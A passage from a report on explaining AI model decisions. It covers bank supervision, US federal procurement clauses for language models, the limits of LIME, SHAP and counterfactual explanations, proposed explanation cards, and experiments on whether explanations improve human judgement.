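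The American and Japanese approaches therefore let a bank use a model whose history it doesn't know. They also weaken the seller's incentive to disclose information, since the bank can complete its validation without the seller's help. The Emirati rule strengthens that incentive, because a secretive seller loses the sale. But if supervisors read "fully understood" literally, the rule would exclude every large language model, including those whose developers publish their weights. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that even when the weights are public, it is still hard to determine what such a model can and cannot do.

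A better rule might specify what a bank has to understand for each use. A bank that uses a language model to summarise internal memos can check the summaries against the memos, but a bank that uses one to refuse loans needs to know much more. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, came close to such a rule in a 2021 handbook, which requires determining whether a model is explainable enough for its use.

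The EU has tried to improve the information available about general-purpose models, such as the language models that many companies build products on. Its Code of Practice includes a form listing what developers need to share. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think this eases the problem somewhat. A completed form could help a bank assess the language model inside a product it buys, but the bank can't use it to find out what the finished product did with a particular customer's data.

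### Five limitations of explanation techniques

A bank can also apply explanation techniques itself to a model it has bought, as long as it can run enough inputs through the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations of these techniques that supervisors should bear in mind when a bank presents the results.

| Limitation | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation may not reflect how the model reached its decision. |
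| Instability | A small change in the input can produce a very different explanation. |
| Inability to generalise | An explanation may not hold for a wider population or set of data. |
| No ground truth | There is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. |
| Misleading interpretations | A misleading explanation can look plausible. |

Suppose a validator computes SHAP values for 200 refused applications and reports that income was the main factor in most of them. The finding might not hold for the bank's other applicants, and it might change if the validator altered the applications slightly. If LIME ranked debts above income for the same people, the validator would have no agreed standard for deciding which method was right. Because people expect income to matter in lending, they might not question the SHAP result.

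Pérez-Cruz and colleagues still want banks to use these techniques on black-box models, and suggest that supervisors may need to require several to serve different audiences. Using several techniques doesn't make up for the lack of a ground truth, since two may agree because they share a weakness.

The supervisor also has to understand the submission. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at a time, and they warn that training supervisory staff to assess explanations will be "no trivial task". A bank could comply with a demand for explanations with several hundred pages that nobody at the supervisor can judge.

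### What US agencies ask for when they buy a language model

Surveys are a weak guide to what business buyers want. The Institute of International Finance and EY found in their annual survey that explainability was the issue financial firms raised most with supervisors. But the institute represents the industry, EY sells consulting services, and firms may raise a topic often without being ready to pay for it. Contracts are better evidence because buyers commit money in them. The US federal government has published its contract terms in unusual detail.

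*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-26-04, told federal agencies what to request from sellers of language models. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. The memorandum implements the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It therefore covers what the government needs to check those two qualities, which may not be what a bank would ask for.

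Agencies must request at least four things: an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card, which summarizes matters such as training, risks and test scores; guidance for users; and a way for users to report bad outputs. They can ask for more if the planned use calls for it, including the system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives along with each user's question), bias test results, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. They may also ask for features that make a model cite its sources or otherwise show where its output came from, which comes close to explaining the output.

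The memorandum also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, making sellers disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. Without the weights, an agency has only black-box access and the seller's documentation.

M-26-04 covers all language models that agencies buy, except those in national security systems. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. It will expire in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

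The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) shows how the memorandum translates into contract terms. The department's standard clause requires the documents on Vought's minimum list. Contractors must also give advance written notice of material changes to the model, its training data or its safety policies that are likely to affect the truthfulness, neutrality or safety of its outputs. They must test for bias, for instance with pairs of prompts that differ only in political slant, and check at least once a year that the system still complies. They must also provide features that let the government log and audit interactions and monitor the model's performance over time.

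The clause is stricter about neutrality than about accuracy. The contractor warrants only that it used "reasonably designed processes" to promote factual outputs, so a false answer is not in itself a breach, although the contractor must take corrective measures if the government reports repeated errors. The contractor must also ensure that default responses do not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. This is a promise about results, and it is hard to see how any seller could be sure of keeping it for every question a user might ask. If a contractor fails to correct a breach, the department can withhold payment, suspend functions or terminate the contract.

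The clause does not require the contractor to explain individual outputs. The department's staff must consider "explainability requirements" in an assessment they complete before buying, so they could add such a duty for a particular purchase, although it is not one of the standard terms.

### From a summary of reasoning to a record of steps

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, considered asking for something like an explanation. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes a June 2026 draft that required a language model to be able to summarise its reasoning from input to output, in a form the government could audit.

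According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the final clause, in force since 19 October 2026, instead requires a system that uses intermediate steps, such as retrieving documents or acting as an agent, to provide a summary of the steps it records. Users must be able to see this summary in the interface, if there is one, and administrators must be able to get an audit trail through a software connection. The clause explicitly does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

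This is less ambitious than the draft but easier to enforce. Suppose an agency's assistant tells a veteran that a benefit claim was late. The recorded steps might show that the assistant searched a database of rules, opened a version from 2019 and drafted its reply. An official can check each step against the database's own records and notice that the rule is out of date. If the assistant had written an account of its reasoning instead, the official would have to decide whether to believe it. But the recorded steps don't show why the assistant chose the old version, or whether the rule affected the answer.

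The status of the logs is uncertain. The clause gives the government ownership of its data, including the model's outputs, but Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* reports that the definition of outputs excludes metadata and logs. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes a separate category for records that reveal how the government works, which may include some logs. An agency that expects to investigate old decisions would be wise to export its audit trail regularly instead of assuming the contractor must keep it.

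The final clause also requires less of contractors on how their models behave. The June draft required them to "ensure" that their models were truthful and neutral. They now need only use "reasonable efforts" to make the model respond factually, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. In return, the government keeps the right to run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and can suspend use of the model at any time.

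Pérez-Cruz and colleagues complain that bank rules don't make clear what counts as a change to an AI model. The GSA clause is more definite. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) lists its deadlines:

- 30 days' notice before a material change, such as adding or replacing a language model
- five business days to pass on the news that a developer is retiring a model
- 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, once the contractor knows of it
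- 72 hours to report a security incident affecting government data, followed by daily updates until it is resolved

FedScoop adds a seven-day limit for reporting changes that materially increase bias, weaken safeguards or make the outputs less truthful.

Many contractors build their products on another company's language model and may learn of a change only when that company tells them. Legal 500 warns that these contractors can still be responsible, and advises them to write matching duties into their own supply contracts. The bank in the loan example would face the same difficulty if its seller relied on a third firm's model.

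The clause applies only to GSA purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. For now it is an agency policy that GSA can rescind, with formal rulemaking to follow. Private buyers with less bargaining power may not get the same terms.

### Which requests could an external explanation meet?

An external explanation can meet some of these requests completely and others hardly at all.

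| What the buyer or supervisor wants | Typical examples | Could an outside observer supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of an output | Reasons for a loan refusal, the main factors behind a score | Yes, if the explanation is faithful |
| Documents about the system | Intended purpose, training data, test results, system prompts | Test results only |
| Records of what it did | Inputs, outputs, model version, documents retrieved | Partly, if the recording starts beforehand |
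| Promises about what it will do | Neutrality, accuracy, notice of changes | No, but an observer can check some of them |

Buyers can measure a model's accuracy or test it for bias without the seller's help if the licence allows it and they have suitable test cases. But only the seller, or someone with access to its files, can tell them what purpose the seller had in mind, where it got its training data, or whether it altered the model for a foreign government.

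A bank can record much of what a model does by placing its own software between the model and its staff. The software would store each application, its score and the time. It would miss anything on the seller's computers, such as a switch to a new version or a search through a database, unless the seller reported it. The bank also has to install the software before making a decision that someone later disputes.

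An outside observer can look for signs that a seller has broken a promise. For example, a buyer worried about unannounced changes could put the same 500 test questions to a language model every month and compare the answers. The model's output is partly random, so some answers will differ even if nothing has changed. A fall from 90% correct to 87% might be chance, and the buyer would need to ask each question several times to find out. If the fall proved real, the buyer would know something had changed but would still need the contract to make the seller correct it.

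## What do researchers require of an explanation, and do the standard methods provide it?

An outside observer can give reasons for a loan refusal, provided that the explanation is faithful. Researchers have several ways to test faithfulness, and many researchers also ask whether similar applicants receive similar explanations, whether different methods agree, and whether the recipient learns anything about the model that the decision alone did not reveal.

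Much of this research examines LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, three methods from 2016 and 2017. Each answers a narrow question, often well. But people tend to read the answer as a description of how the model behaves in general, which it may not be for a complicated model.

### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which fits a small, readable model to the scores of altered copies of an application. They describe the application using entries a person can read, such as "has savings" or "no missed payments", and change a random selection of them in each copy. Each copy gets a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is a width the analyst chooses. The readable model is a weighted sum of a few entries that predict the scores well, fitted so that errors on the heavily weighted copies count most.

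The coefficients in that sum are the explanation. The choice of σ determines what counts as near. A copy at distance σ gets 37% of the weight of the original application, and one at twice that distance gets less than 2%.

In one early trial, LIME exposed a fault in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues had trained the classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back from training. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a coincidental pattern in the data, which could not be seen from its accuracy.

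The method works less well where a model doesn't behave like a weighted sum. Suppose a bank's model approves people with one, two or three credit cards and refuses everyone else. For an applicant with two cards, the best straight line through the nearby scores is flat, so LIME would suggest that the number of cards makes no difference. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful explanation of this form if the model is highly non-linear even close to the applicant. They suggested measuring how well the sum fits the model's scores on the altered copies and showing readers the result. In the credit card example, showing the applicant the poor fit would at least warn them that the explanation may be wrong.

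### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) uses Shapley values to divide a score among the features that produced it. Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to share a team's winnings among its players.

The calculation starts from the average score of all applicants, called the baseline. The analyst reveals the applicant's features one at a time and notes how far the average moves at each step. The size of a step depends on which features came earlier, so the analyst repeats this for every possible order and takes the mean. For feature i, the result is

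φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, M is the number of features, and v(S) is the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations to average, so analysts usually estimate the values. KernelSHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's estimators, is a version of LIME with a particular choice of weights.

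Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the baseline and the features' values add up to the applicant's score.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent gets no credit.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its credit does not fall.

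LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this theorem does not determine what v(S) should be, and the choice can greatly change the explanation. Suppose a model scores applicants 1 if they have a verified income and 0 if they don't. Half of them have one, so the baseline is 0.5. Exactly the same people have a current account at the bank, which the model ignores. Consider an applicant with both. If the analyst computes v(S) from real applicants, knowing about the account reveals the income, and each feature gets 0.25. If the analyst mixes the features of different applicants, which breaks the link between them, income gets 0.5 and the account gets nothing. The second answer is closer to what the model does, but the analyst has to run the model on people who don't exist, such as someone with a verified income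 and no account.

### Two models with the same SHAP values

Once the analyst has chosen v(S), a model has exactly one set of SHAP values for each applicant, but many models can share the same set.

Suppose a model scores applicants on only two conditions, having a verified income and having no missed payments. Half of all applicants meet each condition, and the two are independent. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.4.

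| Applicant meets | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 1 | 1 |
| Only one | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | −1 |

An applicant who meets both conditions scores 1 under either model, and both models have a baseline of 0.25. Under model A, learning that the applicant meets one condition raises the average by 0.25, to 0.5, and learning about the other raises it by 0.5, to 1. Each condition comes first in half of the orderings, so each gets the mean of the two increases, 0.375. Under model B, the first increase is 0.5, to 0.75, and the second is 0.25, to 1, so each condition again gets 0.375.

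The applicant therefore gets the same explanation from both models. But if the applicant later misses a payment and reapplies, model A will refuse the loan and model B will approve it.

The explanation does rule out some models. It fits any model that gives 1 to people who meet both conditions, s to people who meet only one and −2s to people who meet neither. Model A has s = 0 and model B has s = 0.5. Someone worried about missing a payment needs to know whether s is at least 0.4, and the SHAP values don't show that.

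### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation would distinguish these two models because, for the same applicant, the nearest refused application fails one condition under model A and both under model B.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, the bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The researchers believed at the time that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, a position the Court of Justice has since rejected, but they wanted banks to offer counterfactuals anyway.

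To find one, the analyst chooses a target score y′ and searches for the altered application x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model and x is the original application. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises straying from the original. The analyst raises λ until the score is close enough to the target, and repeats the search from several random starting points because any one search can get stuck. The different end points can serve as alternative explanations.

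The answer depends heavily on how d measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They then searched for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. One student, with a grade average of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 39, had an above-average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search cut the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the LSAT score, because grade averages span a narrow range and changes to them add little to the distance. For another student, it produced an impossible grade average of −1.6. When Wachter and colleagues instead divided each change by the feature's typical spread, the first student's grade average stayed the same and the LSAT score fell to 34.

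For two black students with below-average predictions, the search changed their race as well as their LSAT scores. This was evidence that race affected the network's predictions for them. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual with race unchanged doesn't prove that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to get a different result.

The search also treats features as independent. Someone who raises their income by changing jobs will have spent less time with their employer, which might lower the score. Wachter and colleagues accept this simplification, partly because applicants can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their data, and a mistake in one entry need not affect the others.

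### Faithfulness and stability

Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

One common measure is infidelity. The tester changes some features, uses the explanation to predict how much the model's score will change, and compares the prediction with the actual change. Larger errors mean a less faithful explanation.

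Such tests can conflict, because which explanation is more faithful can depend on the changes the tester tries. In Model A, SHAP assigns 0.375 to each condition for the applicant who meets both. A rival explanation might assign 1 to each, because the score drops to zero if either is removed. Removing one condition lowers the score by 1, which matches the rival's value exactly. Removing both also lowers the score by 1, but SHAP's values add up to 0.75 and the rival's to 2, so SHAP is closer.

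*XAI-Units* (2025) notes that without a correct answer to compare against, measures such as infidelity usually give only a rough idea of how one method performs relative to others. A bank that reports a good infidelity score has shown that its explanation did better than some alternatives on some changes to the model's input.

Stability can mean that repeated runs on the same application give the same explanation. LIME's copies are random, so two runs can differ. Ribeiro and colleagues thought their method was fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Making more copies helps up to a point. In *The Query Channel*, Karakaya and Ercetin (2026) calculated how many queries to a model a reliable explanation requires in principle. They found that fitting procedures like those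 in LIME and KernelSHAP can fail even with enough queries, so part of the problem lies in how these methods use the scores they collect.

Stability can also mean that similar applicants get similar explanations. This is desirable, but it doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a bank that blamed every refusal on income would give perfectly stable explanations. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, attributes instability to approximating a complex function with a simple one. But sometimes the model itself is the cause, because if it treats two nearly identical applicants very differently, faithful explanations of the two decisions should differ too.

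### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

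The data scientists compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. They did not compare the sizes of LIME and SHAP values, because the two are on different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same rank. If LIME's top three are income, debts and age, and SHAP's are debts, income and savings, feature agreement is two thirds and rank agreement is zero.

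They then ran six explanation methods on models trained on four datasets. One model was a neural network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset with 20 features, and at least as strong for neural networks as for simple logistic regression. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. The exception was image classification, where LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about which patches of an image mattered.

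Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

The problem persists in newer work on lending. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model with 17 features. Eight features appeared in both top tens, but the slight similarity in how the two methods ranked those eight could easily be due to chance. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. A lender in the United States that has to list its principal reasons for a refusal could list different reasons depending on the software it used.

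Two methods can disagree and both be correct. Suppose a model adds two points for every thousand euros of monthly income and subtracts one for every credit card. An applicant earns exactly the average but has five more cards than average. LIME, which estimates the effect of a small change, should recover the model's own weights of 2 and −1, and so rank income first. SHAP, which divides the difference between the applicant's score and the average score among the features, gives income 0 and cards −5. The applicant may want LIME's answer to decide what to do next, and SHAP's to learn what set the application apart.

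Another response is to train the model so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers adjust the amount of disagreement during training. This could leave a bank with fewer conflicting explanations to account for, but it produces a different model, and the main attraction of explaining a model from outside is that the model doesn't have to change.

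### Does an explanation narrow down the model?

Suppose an applicant asks why the bank refused them, and the bank replies that their score was 38, which they already knew. The answer is true, depends on the model, and will be the same however often they ask, but it is useless.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, devised a test that such an answer fails. It starts with every model that the bank might be using, given what the recipient already knows. Recipients who learn their score can discard every model that would have given a different score, and if they receive an explanation, they can also discard every model that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is *non-trivial* if it rules out at least one model that the score did not. It is *informative* if the remaining models also form a less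 complex set.

The measure of complexity is a standard one from learning theory, called Rademacher complexity. Pick n inputs at random and toss a coin to label each +1 or −1. Find the model in the set whose scores best match those random labels, and average the quality of the match over many repetitions:

Rₙ(F) = E [ maximum over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

Here F is the set of models, xᵢ are the inputs and σᵢ are the coin tosses. If the set contains a matching model for every possible choice of labels, the recipient learns nothing about other decisions from knowing that the bank's model belongs to the set.

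The complexity can be calculated for the two-condition example. Suppose the applicant who scored 1 knows only that score and that all scores lie between −1 and 1, and take n = 1. A quarter of the time, the random input is a person who also meets both conditions. That person's score is fixed, so its average match with the coin is 0. Otherwise, some model in the set matches the coin perfectly, so the complexity is 0.75. The SHAP values then restrict the set to models that give a score of s to people who meet one condition and −2s to people who meet neither, so s must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The best match is 0.5 for the first group and 1 for the second, which reduces the complexity to 0.5.

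The SHAP explanation is therefore informative here, even though it doesn't settle what one missed payment would do. Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. Whether an explanation is informative also depends on what the recipient already knew. If the applicant already knew that the bank used either model A or model B, the same SHAP values would be uninformative, because they fit both models.

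### Results for gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues applied this test to four kinds of explanation. A gradient explanation gives, for each feature, the rate at which the score would change if that feature changed slightly, which is roughly what LIME estimates. An anchor is a rule such as "income below €2,000 and more than three credit cards", together with its precision, the share of people fitting the rule who get the same decision.

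| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, or a linear one with tiny, steep ripples | the slope is limited and changes only gradually |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
| Anchor without exceptions | – | the model is any decision tree |
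| Counterfactual, not proven nearest | any continuous function or a tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited, or the score can change only so fast and the recipient learns the new score |
| Counterfactual, proven nearest | – | the model is any continuous function or decision tree |

The negative results all use a similar construction. For gradients, one can alter any model in a tiny area around the applicant so that its slope there matches the explanation, without changing its other scores. One therefore cannot infer anything about anyone else's score from the slope.

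The result for SHAP is more surprising, because SHAP values average over people very different from the applicant. But they depend only on the overall average score and on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can behave differently for people who earn exactly €2,000 than for everyone else. SHAP fails the test even for models that add up a separate contribution from each feature, if those contributions can change arbitrarily from one feature value to the next. SHAP recovers each contribution exactly for these models, but the contribution of an income of €2,000 can't be used to infer that of €2,001.

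Günther and colleagues describe another problem with SHAP. The version in the most widely used software mixes the features of different people. If two features always move together among real applicants, changing how a model treats these artificial mixtures can change its SHAP values without changing any real decision.

A counterfactual gives the recipient one more input and its result. A sufficiently flexible model can match that result and still give any result on other inputs. If the provider has proved that the counterfactual is the closest application that would have changed the decision, the recipient also learns that every closer application gets the same decision as the original. Practical software looks for a close counterfactual but doesn't prove that it is the closest.

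Every condition that makes these explanations informative either limits the model or adds a guarantee about the region in which the explanation holds. The limits include a maximum tree depth and restrictions on how quickly the model's scores can change. The guarantees include an anchor without exceptions, a proof that a counterfactual is the nearest one, and a guarantee that the gradient changes only gradually within a stated distance of the applicant. This last guarantee makes the gradient informative for models whose slope is limited, even if the slope can change abruptly beyond that distance.

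Post-hoc methods were meant to explain any model without restricting its design. Under this test, a bank that sends explanations with no further guarantee has to accept some restrictions on its model, show that the model already satisfies them, or choose a simpler model from the start. A bank that offers a guarantee can keep its complicated model, but someone who can examine the model closely has to do extra work for each explanation.

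### How far the theorem reaches

The paper's title is broader than its proofs, which cover particular explanation methods and particular sets of models. The general claim, that a model with useful explanations for every input must be simple, remains a conjecture. The proofs also concern only explanations of single outputs. Günther and colleagues add that many uninformative explanations together are still uninformative, but they do not examine other kinds of evidence, such as a statistical test of how a model treats thousands of randomly chosen applicants.

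The sets of models are worst cases. The set of all decision trees includes ones that approve an applicant with an income of €2,000.00 and refuse one with €2,000.01 for no reason, which no sensible bank would want. A recipient who has good reason to think the bank's model is better behaved can learn more from an explanation than the theorem allows, but few applicants have such a reason, and the explanation doesn't provide one.

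The test also has only two outcomes, pass or fail. SHAP passes it for trees of limited depth whether the limit is 3 or 300, although a tree of depth 300 could be too intricate for the explanation to be useful in practice. Günther and colleagues say the next step is to measure how much information an explanation carries.

An explanation can be "not informative" and still be true, and even useful. If a bank truthfully says that £45,000 would have secured the loan with everything else unchanged, someone who reaches exactly that position will get the loan, as long as the bank keeps the same model. This doesn't count under the test, because a single exact position is a vanishingly small part of all the possible ones. Günther and colleagues conclude that, without further assurances, one can't deduce any tangible information from these explanations, which is a little stronger than what the theorem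 shows. They also find it hard to imagine that current methods would be appropriate under the AI Act. But a court applying Article 86 would ask whether an explanation was clear and meaningful, and it might accept less than a mathematician would.

### Explanation cards

The explanation cards that Günther and colleagues proposed in 2026 are an attempt to supply the missing guarantees.

They illustrate the need with an invented applicant, aged 32, who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in the bank. A lender refuses the applicant a loan and says a balance of $14,000 would have changed the result. The applicant plans to save $5,000 a year for two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being 34 by then would make no difference. The applicant may also suppose that people in similar circumstances would need a similar increase.

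None of this follows from the counterfactual. Günther and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether people had high incomes, and then plotted its decisions. In their example, working a few more hours than the counterfactual suggested changed the prediction from favourable back to unfavourable.

They proved that a counterfactual becomes informative if the provider can specify either a region around it in which the favourable result holds, or a region around the original application in which the same change would work for everybody. A promise that "more is always better" for one feature is not enough by itself, because it covers only people who match the counterfactual exactly in every other respect.

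Their sample card is for a loan applicant who has no savings and could get the loan by saving 100 Deutschmarks. It includes both kinds of region. It gives the conditions under which this advice remains valid, and it says who else would receive the same advice: applicants younger than 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings. The size of these regions matters as much as their existence, because a guarantee that held only for savings between 100 and 101 Deutschmarks would pass the mathematical test but be of little use.

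In the SHAP example, a doctor uses a model to assess whether a 43-year-old patient has heart disease. The patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22, and a plot for many patients shows the values rising with age. The doctor might conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. For one patient in the paper, such a plot rose with age, but the predicted risk fell with age when Günther and colleagues varied only the patient's age. The SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, may also change when age does, which the plot for age doesn't show.

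The plot is reliable only if the model's output is close to a sum of separate contributions from each feature, at least among similar patients. To check this, the card's makers take the 50 most similar patients, vary each one's age, and draw dotted lines to mark the largest and smallest resulting changes in the model's output. The doctor can use the plot if the lines are close together, but the card carries a warning against using it if they are far apart, as they were for one random forest of 100 very deep trees.

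The SHAP card has two weaknesses. Its dotted lines cover only the patients the provider tried, but the theorem behind the card requires a guarantee for every possible patient in the region. The guarantee can also be very loose. For scores between 0 and 1, a guarantee that each SHAP value will stay within a certain tolerance counts as informative if the tolerances add up to less than the patient's score. If the score is 0.7, tolerances totalling 0.69 would qualify, even though similar patients could then score anything from 0.01 to 1.

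Günther and colleagues argue that cards could help sellers comply with Article 13 of the AI Act, because deployers would learn how to interpret an output and where the explanation stops being reliable. A bank could then draw on the seller's card for the explanation it must give an applicant under Article 86. Günther and colleagues expect sellers to rely heavily on the technical standards that European standards bodies are now preparing, since a seller that follows the published standards is presumed to comply.

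This is a reasonable case for cards as one part of compliance. Article 86 also requires the bank to explain what role the system played in its decision, and a card about the model doesn't show whether a loan officer looked at the file. Article 13 does not clearly require a card for each output, so sellers may not provide them unless the standards require them or customers insist.

The cards also rest on guesses about what people infer from an explanation. Applicants may plausibly assume that a higher balance can't hurt, and doctors may plausibly read a rising line as a rising risk, but Günther and colleagues have not tested either assumption. They leave user studies to future work, including studies of whether the cards prevent the mistakes they target. Most applicants could probably follow the loan card, which is a few short paragraphs. A busy doctor could easily misread the SHAP card, which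 has a plot for every feature, each with dots, a fitted line and two dotted boundaries.

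## Do explanations help people judge an AI system's output?

Most transparency rules assume that people can use an accurate explanation to catch a wrong output, recognise discrimination or work out how to get a different decision. Experiments only weakly support this assumption.

Suppose a loan officer sees the scoring model's recommendation before making the final decision. The officer should follow good recommendations and override bad ones. Researchers call it over-reliance when people follow bad recommendations and under-reliance when they reject good ones. To find out whether explanations help, an experimenter has to compare officers who see the recommendation and an explanation with officers who see only the recommendation. If the comparison group saw neither, the experimenter couldn't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the recommendation.

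### Telling good advice from bad

The measured benefit of explanations depends heavily on the comparison group. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options. People who had AI advice with explanations did better than people who worked alone (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people who had the advice without explanations (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort the result, tended to find larger gains, so the real benefit may be even smaller.

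A small average effect can hide larger effects that cancel out. An experiment published by Bansal and colleagues in 2021 gave an early sign of this. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) recounts that participants were more willing to accept AI advice when it came with an explanation, but were no more accurate. This would be expected if explanations made people accept more good advice and more bad advice.

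In the working paper *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues measured how explanations affect people's accuracy when an AI system is right and when it is wrong. They gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 real cases each. The students estimated how likely various diagnoses were, received advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, and then revised their estimates. A random subset of the students also saw an explanation with the advice. GPT-4 was right 73.4% of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

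Weighting the two effects by how often each situation arose gives a net gain of about 1.9 points:

0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 ≈ 1.9

The paper reports a net gain of 3.2 points, which is roughly the first term alone, without the second subtracted. If the two effects stayed the same size, explanations would raise average accuracy whenever the advice was right more than about 52% of the time. But hospitals have doctors check an AI's advice mainly because it is sometimes wrong, and in those cases the explanations lowered accuracy.

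Khanna and colleagues estimate that students treated explained advice as if GPT-4 were right 88% of the time when the advice was correct, and 79% of the time when it was incorrect. Students gave correct advice somewhat more weight than incorrect advice, but trusted both too much. Those who were least sure of the diagnosis beforehand were affected most, gaining 13.8 points from explanations of correct advice and losing 14.4 from explanations of incorrect advice. Students also underestimated how persuasive the explanations would be.

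One likely reason is that a language model can argue as fluently for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one. Khanna and colleagues contrast their result with research on people who give each other financial advice, who tend to give richer and therefore more convincing explanations when their answers are correct.

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post, reports another trial in which language-model explanations had no benefit. Researchers affiliated with Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington had evaluators review proposals alone, with a language model's pass-or-reject verdict, or with the verdict and a written rationale. The verdict alone brought evaluators closer to the judgement of four human experts, but adding the rationale did not. Agreement with four experts is a softer standard than a correct diagnosis, since experts can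 reasonably disagree about a proposal.

### Noticing discrimination

Discrimination is harder to see than an ordinary mistake because it usually shows only when someone compares many decisions. A refused applicant sees one.

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built an extremely discriminatory model. It predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, and that everyone else would pass. The model was right 93.7% of the time because most candidates of every group pass, but predicting a pass for everybody would have been right 94.8% of the time.

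In the experiment, 83 participants each judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a line about the university where computer scientists had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's marks and short profiles of similar candidates. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two, and trusted it more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either of the other groups.

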